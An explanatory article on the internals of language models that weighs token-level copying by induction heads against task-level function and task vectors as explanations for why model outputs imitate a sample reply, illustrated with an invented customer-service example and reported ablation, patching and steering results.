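# What token-level copying can and cannot explain when a language model imitates a sample output

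## What has to be explained when an output resembles a sample?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. People usually direct it with instructions, but they can also include a sample output in the prompt, which is the text the model has to continue. A sample output is a finished example of the text they want. Models often follow it in more respects than the person intended. They repeat names and phrases word for word, and they match the sample's layout, length and tone and, where the sample works through a problem, its way of reasoning. Anchoring is the influence of a sample output on a feature of the model's own output. Research on the internals of language models has found two kinds of mechanism that could produce anchoring. One copies particular words from the prompt, and the other works from an internal representation of the task. How much each contributes may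 well differ from one feature to the next.

An invented case from customer service makes the features easier to tell apart. A support worker gives a model one earlier reply as a sample output:

> Hi Marisa, thanks for flagging this. The refund for your March order went out on Tuesday. All the best, Oren Tully

The worker then asks for a reply to a second customer, Daniel, whose charger arrived broken, and mentions that a replacement leaves the warehouse on Friday. The model writes:

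> Hi Daniel, thanks for flagging this. Your replacement charger will leave our warehouse on Friday. All the best, Oren Tully

The two replies share a sign-off name, a phrase, an order of parts and a brisk, friendly tone, and they are about the same length (21 and 20 words). Only the name and the phrase consist of words that appear in the sample. A verbatim match is weaker evidence of copying when the words are more common. The name "Oren Tully" almost certainly came from the sample, because a model would hardly ever produce it otherwise. "Thanks for flagging this" is a stock customer service phrase that a model might have written without the sample.

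The order of the parts is harder to classify. No word in the sample means "greeting, then thanks, then one fact, then a name", but "Hi" and "All the best" mark where parts begin, so a model that reproduced those words in sequence would also reproduce some of the order. The sample doesn't state its length either, though a reply that has copied the sign-off has also reached its natural end. Tone depends partly on words that recur ("Hi", "thanks") and partly on the wording of the new sentence about the charger, which shares only "your" and "on" with the sentence about the refund. "Daniel" is also copied, but from the request rather than the sample, and the reply would be useless without it.

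### How a model arrives at the next word

A model splits text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words; a rare surname such as "Tully" may take two. For the next position, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts these scores into probabilities. A token with logit z has probability exp(z) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. The difference between two logits therefore determines the ratio of their probabilities, so a token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is about twenty times as likely. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. Producing "Oren Tully" therefore takes several choices, and "Oren" is already in the model's reply when the system chooses "Tully".

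Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes the transformer as a set of components that read from and write to a shared residual stream. The stream holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each position in the text. Each vector starts as an encoding of the token at its position and then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. After any layer, the vector equals the initial encoding plus everything the layers so far have added.

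Each layer contains a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms each position separately, and attention heads, which move information between positions. A head assigns a weight to each position up to and including the current one, reads from all of them in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the current vector. Anything in the sample that influences the reply has to pass through attention heads, because only they carry information between positions. Finding that an attention head takes part in anchoring therefore does little to decide between the two explanations, which differ over what the head carries.

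### Two explanations for one token

Research on in-context learning, in which a model does a task shown in the prompt without any change to its weights, offers two explanations. The first is token-level copying, in which the model raises the probability of a token because it followed a matching context earlier in the prompt. One example is an induction head, which *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) defines as a head that looks up what followed the current token earlier and promotes it. The second is a task-level representation, which is internal activity that encodes the task and shapes the output. One example is a function vector, which *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) describes as the summed activations of a few critical attention heads.

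Copying and a task representation can both act on the same token. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so their direct effects on a logit also add up. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), a component that writes with strength *a* along a fixed direction changes a token's logit by *a* times the inner product of that direction with the token's output vector, before a final rescaling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "All the best" a copying head adds 3 to the logit of "Oren", while a representation of the task "close with a staff member's name" adds 1 to the logit of every plausible name, including "Oren". A reader who sees only the name in the finished reply cannot recover these two contributions. Contributions can also be negative. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that some of the heads that respond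 to the task work against the correct answer.

### Looking inside the model

Some questions can be answered without access to the model's internals. If the worker changes the name in the sample and the name in the reply changes with it, the sample caused the name in the reply, but the test doesn't show how. To find out how, researchers rely mainly on probes, ablation, activation patching and steering. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort the resulting claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which rises from associations to the effects of interventions to counterfactuals about a single case. They argue that evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next.

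Probes provide the weakest kind of evidence about how a model produced an output. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains on internal activity, for instance to predict from the residual stream at the end of the prompt how many words the reply will have. If it predicts well on new prompts, information about length is present at that point, but the model may not use it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 74% of the trials in which the model had answered wrongly, 37 times the rate of chance. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a more direct test of whether a model uses what a probe detects, on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The researchers broke a probe for true and false statements down into smaller features and disabled these in groups. Disabling features that mattered to both the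 probe and the model flipped up to 27% of the outputs, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. A probe's failure is also weak evidence, since the information may be present in a form too complicated for the probe to detect.

Ablation tests whether a model needs a component to produce an output. The researcher disables the component, by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts, and checks what the model can no longer do. If "Oren" disappears from the reply when a head is disabled, the reply depended on that head, at least for prompts of this kind. If the name survives, the head may still have contributed, because other components often make up for the loss. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a measurement in which other components made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so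 the disabled component looked less than a third as important as it was.

Backup heads are hard to identify before the primary heads are disabled. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines eight known backup heads among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the damage from ablating each one alone separated the backups from the rest with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much their importance grew once the three primary heads were disabled scored 0.94.

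Researchers disagree about why models compensate for a disabled component. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads as components that normally don't contribute to the task but take over after a disruption. Ahmad and colleagues found components that already opposed the signal before it was disrupted. They scaled the signal in steps from its normal strength (λ = 1) through zero to its inverse (λ = −1) while four models judged statements true or false. A typical downstream component's contribution changed linearly, E(λ) = own + γλ, where "own" is the part that does not depend on the signal. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, which opposes the verdict in the intact model and opposes it less as the signal weakens. The researchers examined 81 downstream directions, selected for their visible link to words for truth and falsehood. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from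 zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. On either account, a copying head could still be the source of a sign-off that survives the head's ablation.

Activation patching replaces internal activity in one run with activity from another, and the two prompts can differ only in the detail being studied. For the sign-off, one prompt would contain the sample by Oren Tully and the other the same sample with the name Ines Marlow. The researcher runs the first prompt and saves the output of one attention head, then runs the second with the saved output in place of the head's own, and measures how far the logits move from "Ines" towards "Oren". If "Oren" ends up with the higher logit, the head's output was sufficient to restore the name. The reverse patch, from the Marlow run into the Tully run, tests whether the head's original output was necessary to keep "Oren" ahead.

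Heimersheim and Nanda warn that breaking a component and restoring it are not symmetric tests, and their reasoning applies to a token with two possible sources. If copying and a task-level representation could each produce "Oren" alone, breaking one at a time would change nothing, and both would look unnecessary. If the name required both, restoring one at a time would change nothing, and each would look insufficient. The choice of prompts matters as much, because whatever represents "close with a name" is the same in the Tully run and the Marlow run. Comparing these runs could therefore expose the heads that carry the name but not the source of the layout.

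A patch can also give the right answer through the wrong mechanism. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that common interventions often put a model into internal states that it does not reach on ordinary text. Many of these states are harmless, but some activate pathways that are normally inactive. To test how easily that happens, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways in four models that were inactive on every test prompt, then had an optimiser search for effective patches. When the planted pathways were of the more visible kinds, 81 to 100% of the successful patches on a pronoun task got most of their effect from them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches appeared to work this way, though the check detects only individual units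 outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful patches on a grammar task looked suspect, but only after the researchers had stopped the optimiser from using the directions most likely to hold the real signal. The risk seems to come mostly from optimised patches, and less from simply swapping one head's output.

Steering adds a vector to a model's internal state. Researchers commonly compute this vector by subtracting the model's average activity under prompts with formal samples from its average under prompts with chatty ones. If adding the vector makes the model chatty when its prompt contains no sample, the vector is sufficient to change the tone. This doesn't show that the model's own tone arises the same way, and Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) give reason to doubt that it does in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They used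 function vectors to steer a Qwen model towards the past tense and a Llama model towards Spanish translation. The effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical natural difference in activity between a prompt with scrambled examples and one with correct examples. At natural size, the vectors had next to no effect. Pasting in the model's own activity from the correct prompt at the steered layer alone yielded under 2% of the gain from pasting it in at that layer and every later one. Shih and colleagues chose both settings because steering worked well in them, so the results are evidence about how successful steering works, not how often it succeeds.

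The easiest way to measure an intervention's effect is by the logit of a single next token, such as the name "Oren". As Barez and colleagues point out, most methods for tracing a computation through a model explain one specific token, and behaviour that unfolds over many generated tokens remains hard to isolate. Order, length and tone all develop over many tokens, so a researcher who wants to ablate or patch their causes has to score whole replies or find a position where the feature depends on one choice, such as the point after "on Friday" where the model either begins the sign-off or starts another sentence.

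## How does token-level copying work, and what can it produce?

In the invented customer service reply, the model wrote "Tully" after "Oren", as in the sample. The best-understood mechanism that could cause this is the induction circuit, a pair of attention heads in different layers that continue a sequence the way it continued earlier in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard account.

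### The induction circuit step by step

An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position up to and including the current one, and gives more weight to positions whose keys better match the query. Separate parameters determine what the head reads at those positions and adds to the current position's vector. In an induction head, a position's key describes the token before it, but the head reads the token at the position itself.

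A token's initial encoding contains nothing about its predecessor, so another head has to add that information first. This is why the circuit needs two layers. If "Oren" and "Tully" are one token each, it works as follows:

1. While the model processes the sample, a previous-token head at "Tully" attends one position back, to "Oren", and adds a mark to the vector at "Tully" that amounts to "Oren came before this". It marks every other position with its predecessor in the same way.
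2. Once "Oren" stands in the reply, the induction head forms a query from it. The query matches the mark at "Tully" in the sample, so the head attends there.
3. The head reads the token at that position and adds it to the current vector in a form that raises the logit of "Tully".

The rule is the same for any pair of tokens, so the circuit can continue a name that never occurred in the training data. Some models seem to get the same result in a different way. Olsson and colleagues found signs that in GPT-2 an earlier head passes on the position of the first "Oren" and that the induction head attends to the position after it.

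An induction head can have a large effect on the output. Suppose "Tully" would have a probability of 2% without the head, and the head adds 4 to its logit. Its odds start at 0.02/0.98, or about 0.020. Adding 4 to the logit multiplies the odds by e⁴, about 54.6, which gives odds of 1.11 and a probability of about 53%. The same addition raises the probability much less when the token starts out very unlikely. If "Tully" started at 0.01%, adding 4 would raise it only to about 0.5%, and reaching 50% would require adding about 9.2.

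### Finding the heads that copy

Researchers look for induction heads with a sequence of random tokens that they repeat once. In ordinary text a model can often guess the next word from general knowledge, but here only the first copy can tell it what comes next in the second. The induction score is a head's average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed its first occurrence. With 32 random tokens, the formula that Arditi (2026) used in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* is

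s = (1/32) × Σ P(i, i − 31), summed over positions i = 33 to 64,

where P(i, j) is the head's attention from position i to position j. A perfect induction head would score 1, and a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.02.

The matching score measures only where a head attends, so Olsson and colleagues also require that the head raise the logit of the token it attends to. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head scored 0.75 for matching and 0.89 for copying, and it repeated names and whole sentences from a novel. Another scored 0.85 for matching but only 0.20 for copying, and it helped to translate between English, French and German.

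The two-step description covers most of what these heads do in very small models. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported replacing the attention of heads in two-layer models with idealised versions. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the performance lost without the previous-token head. For the induction head, matching one token recovered about 65%, and also matching on the last two tokens recovered another 10%.

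### The claim that copying underlies in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including some that match earlier text only loosely, might account for most in-context learning in large models. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This includes more than learning a task from examples, such as learning to expect a character's surname in a novel.

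They followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, this measure rose abruptly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same short period. (A gain of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times the probability, as a geometric average.) The same change improved predictions of repeated phrases and worsened predictions where the text departed from an earlier pattern. For example, the model became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in a text where "Mrs Dursley" had already appeared twice.

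Theory predicts such a jump for the first half of the circuit. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) analysed a one-layer model that learned to copy the previous token, and found that its error fell suddenly at about 300 training sequences. The theory helps explain why the circuit appears abruptly, but it does not show how much in-context learning depends on the circuit.

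Olsson and colleagues used two interventions to test whether induction heads cause in-context learning. First, they changed the architecture so that each key could blend the current token with the previous one, which lets induction heads form in one layer instead of two. One-layer models, which otherwise gained little from context, then showed the jump in in-context learning, and two-layer models showed it earlier. Second, they ablated individual heads in small models. In models without multi-layer perceptrons, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with multi-layer perceptrons, they considered the evidence only suggestive that induction heads were the main cause.

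Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their larger models, so their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models is mainly correlational. They noted that other combinations of heads might form at the same time and contribute to in-context learning. Later researchers tested the claim by ablating heads in larger models.

### A case where copying looked like understanding

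The strongest case for copying comes from a task that researchers first took as evidence of something more abstract. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", on a four-by-four grid. They gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B a random walk across the grid, a list in which each word is a horizontal or vertical neighbour of the one before. The model never saw the grid. Its accuracy, measured as the total probability it gave to valid neighbours, reached about 90% after roughly 1,000 words, compared with about 19% expected by chance.

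Park and colleagues then averaged the model's internal vectors for each word and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. The plotted averages formed the shape of the grid. Words that were neighbours on the grid had moved close together shortly before accuracy rose, so they concluded that the model had reorganised its vectors to fit the grid and that this allowed it to predict the next word.

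They had considered copying and rejected it. If each word were drawn at random from n words, a model that copied perfectly after seeing a word once would have an expected accuracy of 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l after l words. For 25 words, that is 98% after 100 words, and Llama learned much more slowly. A model that needed to see each word twice didn't fit either. But these baselines only rule out a copier that is perfect after one or two occurrences. A real induction head may put only part of its attention on the matching positions, and its effect on the output may have to grow over many occurrences before it outweighs the model's other predictions.

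Arditi argued that an induction circuit is enough to solve the task. Any word that followed "apple" earlier in the walk must be a neighbour of "apple", so repeating an earlier step always gives a valid answer. To test this, Arditi disabled the highest-scoring heads among the model's 1,024:

| Heads disabled | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
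| 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |
| 32 random other heads | about 0.85 |

Removing 32 induction heads left the grid shape intact, but removing the previous-token heads broke it up. According to Arditi, a previous-token head mixes part of the preceding word into each word's vector, and in a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbour. Averaged over many visits, each word's vector therefore contains a blend of its neighbours. When Arditi gave 16 words random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors, the grid appeared in the plot. On this account, the grid is a by-product of copying, but this doesn't explain why it emerges only late in the walk even though previous-token heads are active from the start.

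Results from other models fit the copying account. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested four open models from the Gemma and OLMo families. The models reliably continued a walk that began their own reply. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to reply with the next word, although their internal vectors represented the grid about equally clearly in both cases. Copying would explain the difference, because in the second case formatting tokens separate the last word of the walk from the answer, so an induction head that matches the current token has nothing useful to match.

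The grid may still contribute to accuracy. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed three directions in Llama's residual stream that held most of the grid shape, and accuracy fell from 89% to 70%. Removing three random directions had no such effect. Accuracy was 28% without the top 32 previous-token heads and 20% without both the heads and the grid directions. Ransome concluded that these heads are responsible for most of the performance and that the grid is part of how they contribute.

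Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, go further and argue that copying and a representation of the whole structure operate side by side. They gave Llama walks on a grid and on a ring, then patched its activity at the end of one walk into the end of another that stopped at the same word. Patching late layers shifted Llama's predictions towards that word's neighbours in the first walk's graph, even when the second walk had never shown the word next to those neighbours. This is weaker evidence against copying than it appears, because the first walk had almost certainly shown them together, and a copying head could have written the prediction into the activity before the researchers moved it.

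Their steering experiment is harder to explain by copying alone. They added the average difference between grid and ring activity to the model's activity on new ring walks, and this closed 45% of the gap between the model's preferences for the two graphs. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. But predictions for pairs that the ring walk had not shown were much harder to steer, and the researchers have not yet ablated individual heads.

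Copying therefore explains most of the performance on this task, but how much the grid adds is an open question. The task suits copying unusually well because every repeated step is correct and each word occurs dozens of times in a walk of 1,400 words. A sample output, however, usually contains a given phrase only once or twice, and much of what follows that phrase in the sample would be wrong in the new reply.

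### Copying without many induction heads

Induction heads are one way to copy, and a model can copy well with few of them. *Copy-Paste Language Models*, from October 2026, compares transformers of up to 1.7 billion parameters trained with and without an extra output component that points to an earlier position and copies the token there. In tests on repeated random sequences at a length of 128 tokens, the ordinary models had 13 to 15 heads with an induction score above 0.3, and the models with the extra component had 4.

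The models with fewer induction heads copied better. Versions with at least some layers that could attend to the whole context predicted the second copy almost perfectly at every length tested. Ordinary models got worse as the distance between the copies grew, and at 2,048 tokens one of them did worse than guessing uniformly over its vocabulary.

Ordinary models also use heads other than induction heads to copy. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) reports that in GPT-2 small, the two induction heads are among the 20 heads that contribute most to predicting repeated random tokens. But most of the heads that move names in a separate grammar task also affect the repeated token's logit, some by lowering it. If a model produces a phrase from a sample even after every known induction head is ablated, it may still have copied the phrase.

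### What a copying head can promote

However a model implements copying, what it can produce has a limit. Consider a pure copying head, which raises the logit of any token it reads and leaves all other logits alone. Let α(s) be the head's attention to position s, and let c be the amount by which it would raise a token's logit if it gave that token all its attention. The head then raises the logit of a token v by

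c × Σ α(s), summed over the positions s at which v stands.

The attention weights add up to 1, so the push is never larger than c. If v does not appear in the context, the sum has no terms and the push is zero. The context includes the prompt and whatever the model has written so far. *Copy-Paste Language Models* uses the same kind of sum for its extra component, which can only give probability to tokens in the context.

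A pure copying head lowers the probability of every token absent from the context by the same factor. When "Tully" rises from 2% to 53%, every other token falls to a little under half its earlier probability. If neither "will" nor "should" appears in the context, copying cannot make one more likely relative to the other. Later layers could use a copied token to favour a different one, but this would no longer be token-level copying.

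The limit still leaves many tokens available to copy. In FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web text for training models, about 60% of tokens appear earlier in the same 4,000-token context. For most words in a reply, then, the harder condition to meet may be a matching context. The sample reply contains "for" twice, in "thanks for flagging" and "refund for your". A head that matches only the current token would split its attention between "flagging" and "your", but one that also matches the previous token would attend to "flagging" after "thanks for".

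*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) shows mathematically that a two-layer induction circuit can work without an exact match. When its attention weights are very large, the circuit counts only exact matches. When they are smaller, it also partly counts positions where only some of the context matches, or none of it. If the reply says "thank you for" instead of "thanks for", such a circuit can still promote "flagging", though less strongly.

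One of the attention heads that Olsson and colleagues studied matched text by category. They gave it lines that paired, for example, a month with an animal, and each line ended with a number that labeled its type. After "January bird", the head attended mainly to the number after "April fish", and on similar problems it put about 65% of its attention on correct positions. Although the head matched categories rather than exact words, the number it promoted was already in the prompt.

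Soft matching only changes how a head distributes its attention over the context, so a token absent from the context still gets nothing from the sum. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* reports that when the text begins with a special start token, trained models behave as if they had added a small constant to every token's count. This gives unseen tokens some probability but favours none of them over the others. To promote a particular new word, a head has to change what it carries over, as the translation head does, or as concept induction heads do when they carry over a word's meaning.

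An induction head promotes one token at a time, but it can reproduce a long passage because each copied token becomes the current token for the next match. "All" leads to "the", "the" to "best", and so on to "Tully". This chain preserves the exact wording and order of the original. If the system always picks the most probable token, the chain continues as long as that token is the copied one. If the system picks at random according to the probabilities, the chain can break at any step. With a 99% chance of continuing at each step, it has about a 37% chance of lasting 100 tokens.

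In the reply to Daniel, copying could produce "thanks for flagging this" and "All the best, Oren Tully" as two separate chains. Elsewhere it would favour the wrong word, since "Hi" is followed by "Marisa" in the sample and "on" by "Tuesday". The second chain would have to start from the full stop after "Friday", which matches two places in the sample, one followed by "The" and the other by "All". A head that matched "on Friday." to "on Tuesday." despite the different day would favour "All", and the rest of the sign-off could follow word by word.

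## What is a function vector, and how much of an output can it govern?

A pure copying head cannot favour one word over another when neither is in the prompt, but a model that has read a few examples often has to produce a word that is not there. For example, a capable model completes "hot: cold, early: late, rich:" with "poor", which does not appear in the prompt. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found that the outputs of a small set of attention heads encode the relation between the paired words.

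### How researchers extract the vector

The search began with a rough test on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Todd and colleagues averaged the model's internal state at the last token over a set of antonym prompts, then added this average to its state on a prompt that held a single word and no examples. At layer 12, the addition made the model give the correct antonym in 24.3% of cases. An average of the whole state can contain much that has nothing to do with antonyms, so they went on to isolate the heads that matter:

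1. For a task t, run the model on prompts with correct examples and average each head's output at the last token. Call the average for head h ā(h, t).
2. Build prompts that pair each input with a random answer, so that the examples no longer show the task. Insert ā(h, t) in place of the head's own output and measure the gain in the right answer: effect(h) = P(right answer with ā(h, t) inserted) − P(right answer without it).
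3. Average this effect over prompts and tasks, and rank the heads by it.
4. Add up the averages of the top-ranked heads to get the function vector: v(t) = Σ ā(h, t), summed over those heads.

In GPT-J the top-ranked set has 10 of the 448 heads, and in Llama 2 70B it has 100 of 5,120. The set is the same for every task, and only the averages differ.

For antonyms, a scrambled prompt might read "hot: late, early: cold, rich:". Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-J gives "poor" a probability of 4% here, and 11% once the researcher inserts one head's average from correct antonym prompts. The head's effect on this prompt is then 0.07. After ranking all the heads, the researcher sums the antonym averages of the best ten and adds the result to the model's state at layer 9, while the model reads the end of a prompt that contains only "sharp:". If the vector works, the model answers "blunt".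 In the real experiment GPT-J found the right antonym in 48.2% of such cases. Averages over six tasks, including translation into French and naming capital cities, were higher:

| Model | Prompt | Accuracy without the vector | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | No examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J | Scrambled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | No examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | Scrambled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |

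These figures leave out questions the model got wrong even with ten correct examples, so they measure how much of the model's existing ability the vector recovers. The vector did much better with scrambled examples in the prompt than with none. Scrambled examples still show the layout and the kind of word that should come next, which may explain part of the difference.

The scrambled prompts keep the layout of the correct prompts, so a head that carried only the layout would produce little gain and rank low. The ranking therefore favours heads that carry the relation between input and answer, though these heads may also carry the answer's format.

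### Why copying cannot explain the antonyms

In the test without examples, the prompt contains "sharp" but not "blunt", so a copying head cannot promote the answer. Either information in the vector or computation that the vector triggered made "blunt" more likely than other words missing from the prompt.

The vector could still contain answers from the examples. The top heads attend mainly to those answers, much as induction heads would, and might pass some of them on. Averaging over many prompts would dilute any single answer, but the average might still promote, say, capital cities in general and leave the model to pick the right one. To check, Todd and colleagues applied the model's output matrix directly to each vector to get a score for every token. The vector for capitals gave high scores to "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the vector for plurals gave high scores to plural nouns.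 The antonym vector's high-scoring tokens were "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy", which mostly suggest opposition in general.

Todd and colleagues then built substitute vectors that matched the original vectors' scores for the top 100 tokens. For capitals, the substitute reached 58.1% accuracy against 83.2% for the original, so promoting a class of words explains much of that vector's effect. For antonyms, it reached only 4.8% against 48.2%. Matching the scores of all 50,000 tokens raised accuracy on antonyms to 39.6%, so the missing information is spread across the vocabulary rather than confined to a short list of likely answers. Function vectors also lose most of their effect in late layers, which they take as a sign that the vectors trigger further computation rather than simply raising the answer's score.

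The argument is weaker for tasks whose answer appears in the input. A model can capitalise a word by copying most of it from the input, so a function vector for this task may work by triggering copying. Todd and colleagues found signs that function vectors and copying work together in this way in tasks on lists of countries. They took the vector for "name the capital of the first country", added the vector for "repeat the last item" and subtracted the vector for "repeat the first item". With the combined vector, GPT-J named the capital of the last country with 60% accuracy, compared with 32% when the model had ten examples of that task and 15% with a vector extracted from such examples. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last word into French (6%). Where the arithmetic works, choosing a word from the context and transforming it seem to be separate operations, and a task-level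 representation can direct both.

Like other steering experiments, these show that a function vector can make the model perform the task, but not that the model normally relies on it. Disabling the heads while the examples are in the prompt tests reliance more directly. Researchers have done this to compare these heads with induction heads.

### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) independently found a similar result with a simpler method in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. Their prompts look like "apple → red, lime → green, corn →". A task vector is the model's entire internal state at the last arrow in one middle layer. To keep the real question out of the vector, they extracted it from a prompt ending in a dummy question, such as "plum →". They then ran the model on "corn →" alone and overwrote its state at the arrow with the saved one.

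A function vector averages the outputs of a few attention heads over many prompts, and researchers add it to the model's state. A task vector is the model's entire state at one position in a single prompt, and researchers use it to replace the state. Across 18 tasks and seven models, task vectors preserved roughly 80 to 90% of the accuracy the models reached with examples in the prompt. Without examples or a vector, the models reached only 10 to 20%.

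In another experiment, the researchers gave the model examples of one task and overwrote the state at the last arrow with the vector for a different task. When the examples showed "repeat the last item of the list" and the vector came from "repeat the first item", the model repeated the first item in 78% of cases. With examples of the past tense and a vector for the "-ing" form, it produced the "-ing" form in 95%. In the list task, both possible answers appear in the question, so a copying mechanism could produce either, and the vector usually determined which one the model gave.

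Neither method isolates the whole effect of one sample output. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* averages over many prompts, which removes most of what is particular to any one of them. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. If so, a prompt with one sample would yield a vector built from that sample alone, which could carry the sample's incidental features along with the task.

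### Vectors that work without naming the answer

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), a more recent study, further separates steering from the vocabulary. It computes vectors in a third way, by subtracting the model's average state after prompts without examples from its average state after prompts with correct examples. For each of the 72 combinations of 12 tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Nadaf checked whether the vector steered the model to the right answer, and whether the logit lens could find that answer in the model's unsteered activity. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to an earlier layer, as though that layer were the last.

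Nadaf expected steering to fail where the logit lens could not find the answer. But in 10 of the 72 combinations, steering succeeded more than 10% of the time even though no layer placed the answer among its ten highest-scoring tokens that often. Only 3 combinations had a readable answer but failed steering. A small neural network trained as a probe found the answer in 5 of the 10, so in those the information was present in a form that the logit lens misses. No decoder that Nadaf tried found it in the other 5. The vectors decoded into incoherent lists of tokens, even when they steered with over 90% accuracy. They worked best in layers 2 to 8, while answers became readable only in layers 28 to 32.

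These results would be hard to explain if the vectors only stored copied answers. But a vector that decodes into unrelated tokens in an early layer may still make the model favor particular words later. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, examined this by having a model classify film reviews as positive or negative. Their early-layer vectors also decoded into unrelated tokens. When they estimated how the later layers transform such a vector and applied the rotation part of that transformation, the vector decoded into words related to the task.

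### Instructions and examples

People who include a sample output usually write an instruction too, as the support worker did by asking for a reply to Daniel. If the sample and the instruction produced the same internal representation, findings about one would apply to the other. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from short instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". Their comparison prompts used text that was about as probable as the instruction but uninformative about the task, including instructions for other tasks, instead of scrambled examples.

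In the best models, the vectors raised accuracy on prompts with neither instruction nor examples from below 20% to above 50%. They came largely from different heads than the vectors made from examples. The two methods shared 7 of their top 20 heads in Llama-3.2-3B and only 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, perhaps because they carried different information. In some models, however, adding the same vector twice helped about as much as adding both, so part of the benefit may come from making a larger change to the model's activations.

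The two sets of heads were not interchangeable either. Davidson and colleagues built mixed vectors from the heads found by one method and the average activity found by the other. Heads found with instructions, combined with activity from examples, mostly gave better results than heads found with examples, combined with activity from instructions. They conclude that instructions and examples engage partly overlapping mechanisms, though they cannot rule out a common representation that their method missed.

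They also left out several classification tasks because a short instruction often does not tell a model what form the answer should take, whereas examples do. A sample output also shows that form, so a study of instructions may miss some of what a sample contributes.

### Where the representation appears, and how long it lasts

Most of these tasks end after one word. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* examines where in a prompt usable task vectors form, and whether they last beyond the first word. The main tests used Google's Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and prompts in the form "Q: true A: false". A representation is transferable if moving it to a prompt without examples makes the model do the task. The researchers distinguished this from task identity, which a probe can read but which need not have that effect.

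Once the prompt had shown a full example, task identity was almost perfectly readable at every formatting token tested, even among tasks that used the same vocabulary. Transferable representations were much rarer and appeared mainly at the colon directly before the answer. For most tasks, moving activity from the "Q", the "A" or the line break restored almost no accuracy. More examples made the representation at the final colon more effective in 12 of 14 simple tasks. In the other two, which asked the model to count colours or fruits in a list, the vector recovered less than half of the accuracy the model reached with 32 examples, perhaps because counting requires keeping track of intermediate results.

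To test longer answers, the researchers asked for several words at once. Some prompts repeated one task, such as giving the antonyms "rise, nobody, broken" for "fall, everybody, intact". Others combined different tasks, such as answering "upper, Greece, artists" with an antonym, a capital and a French translation ("lower, Athens, artistes"). A single vector at the colon was enough for some of the repeated tasks and some operations on whole lists, but accuracy often fell from one word to the next. In the mixed tasks, the vector usually worked only for the first part, so the model could produce "lower" and then fail on the capital and the translation.

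The model seems to form a separate representation of each later part when it reaches that part. The researchers moved the model's activity at a comma in a prompt with examples to the matching comma in an answer without them. In the Gemma models, this restored 30 to 46% accuracy for the answer immediately after the comma and less than 1% for anything later. Moving activity from the colon to the same comma restored less than 1% even for the next answer. The restored accuracy was lower than for single tasks, and the researchers suspect that the full representation of a later part is spread over the colon and the commas.

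Function vectors showed the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They did not work at all in Gemma 3, possibly because of how those models normalise their activity. The study moved activity at one token and one layer at a time, so it could have missed representations that span several tokens or layers.

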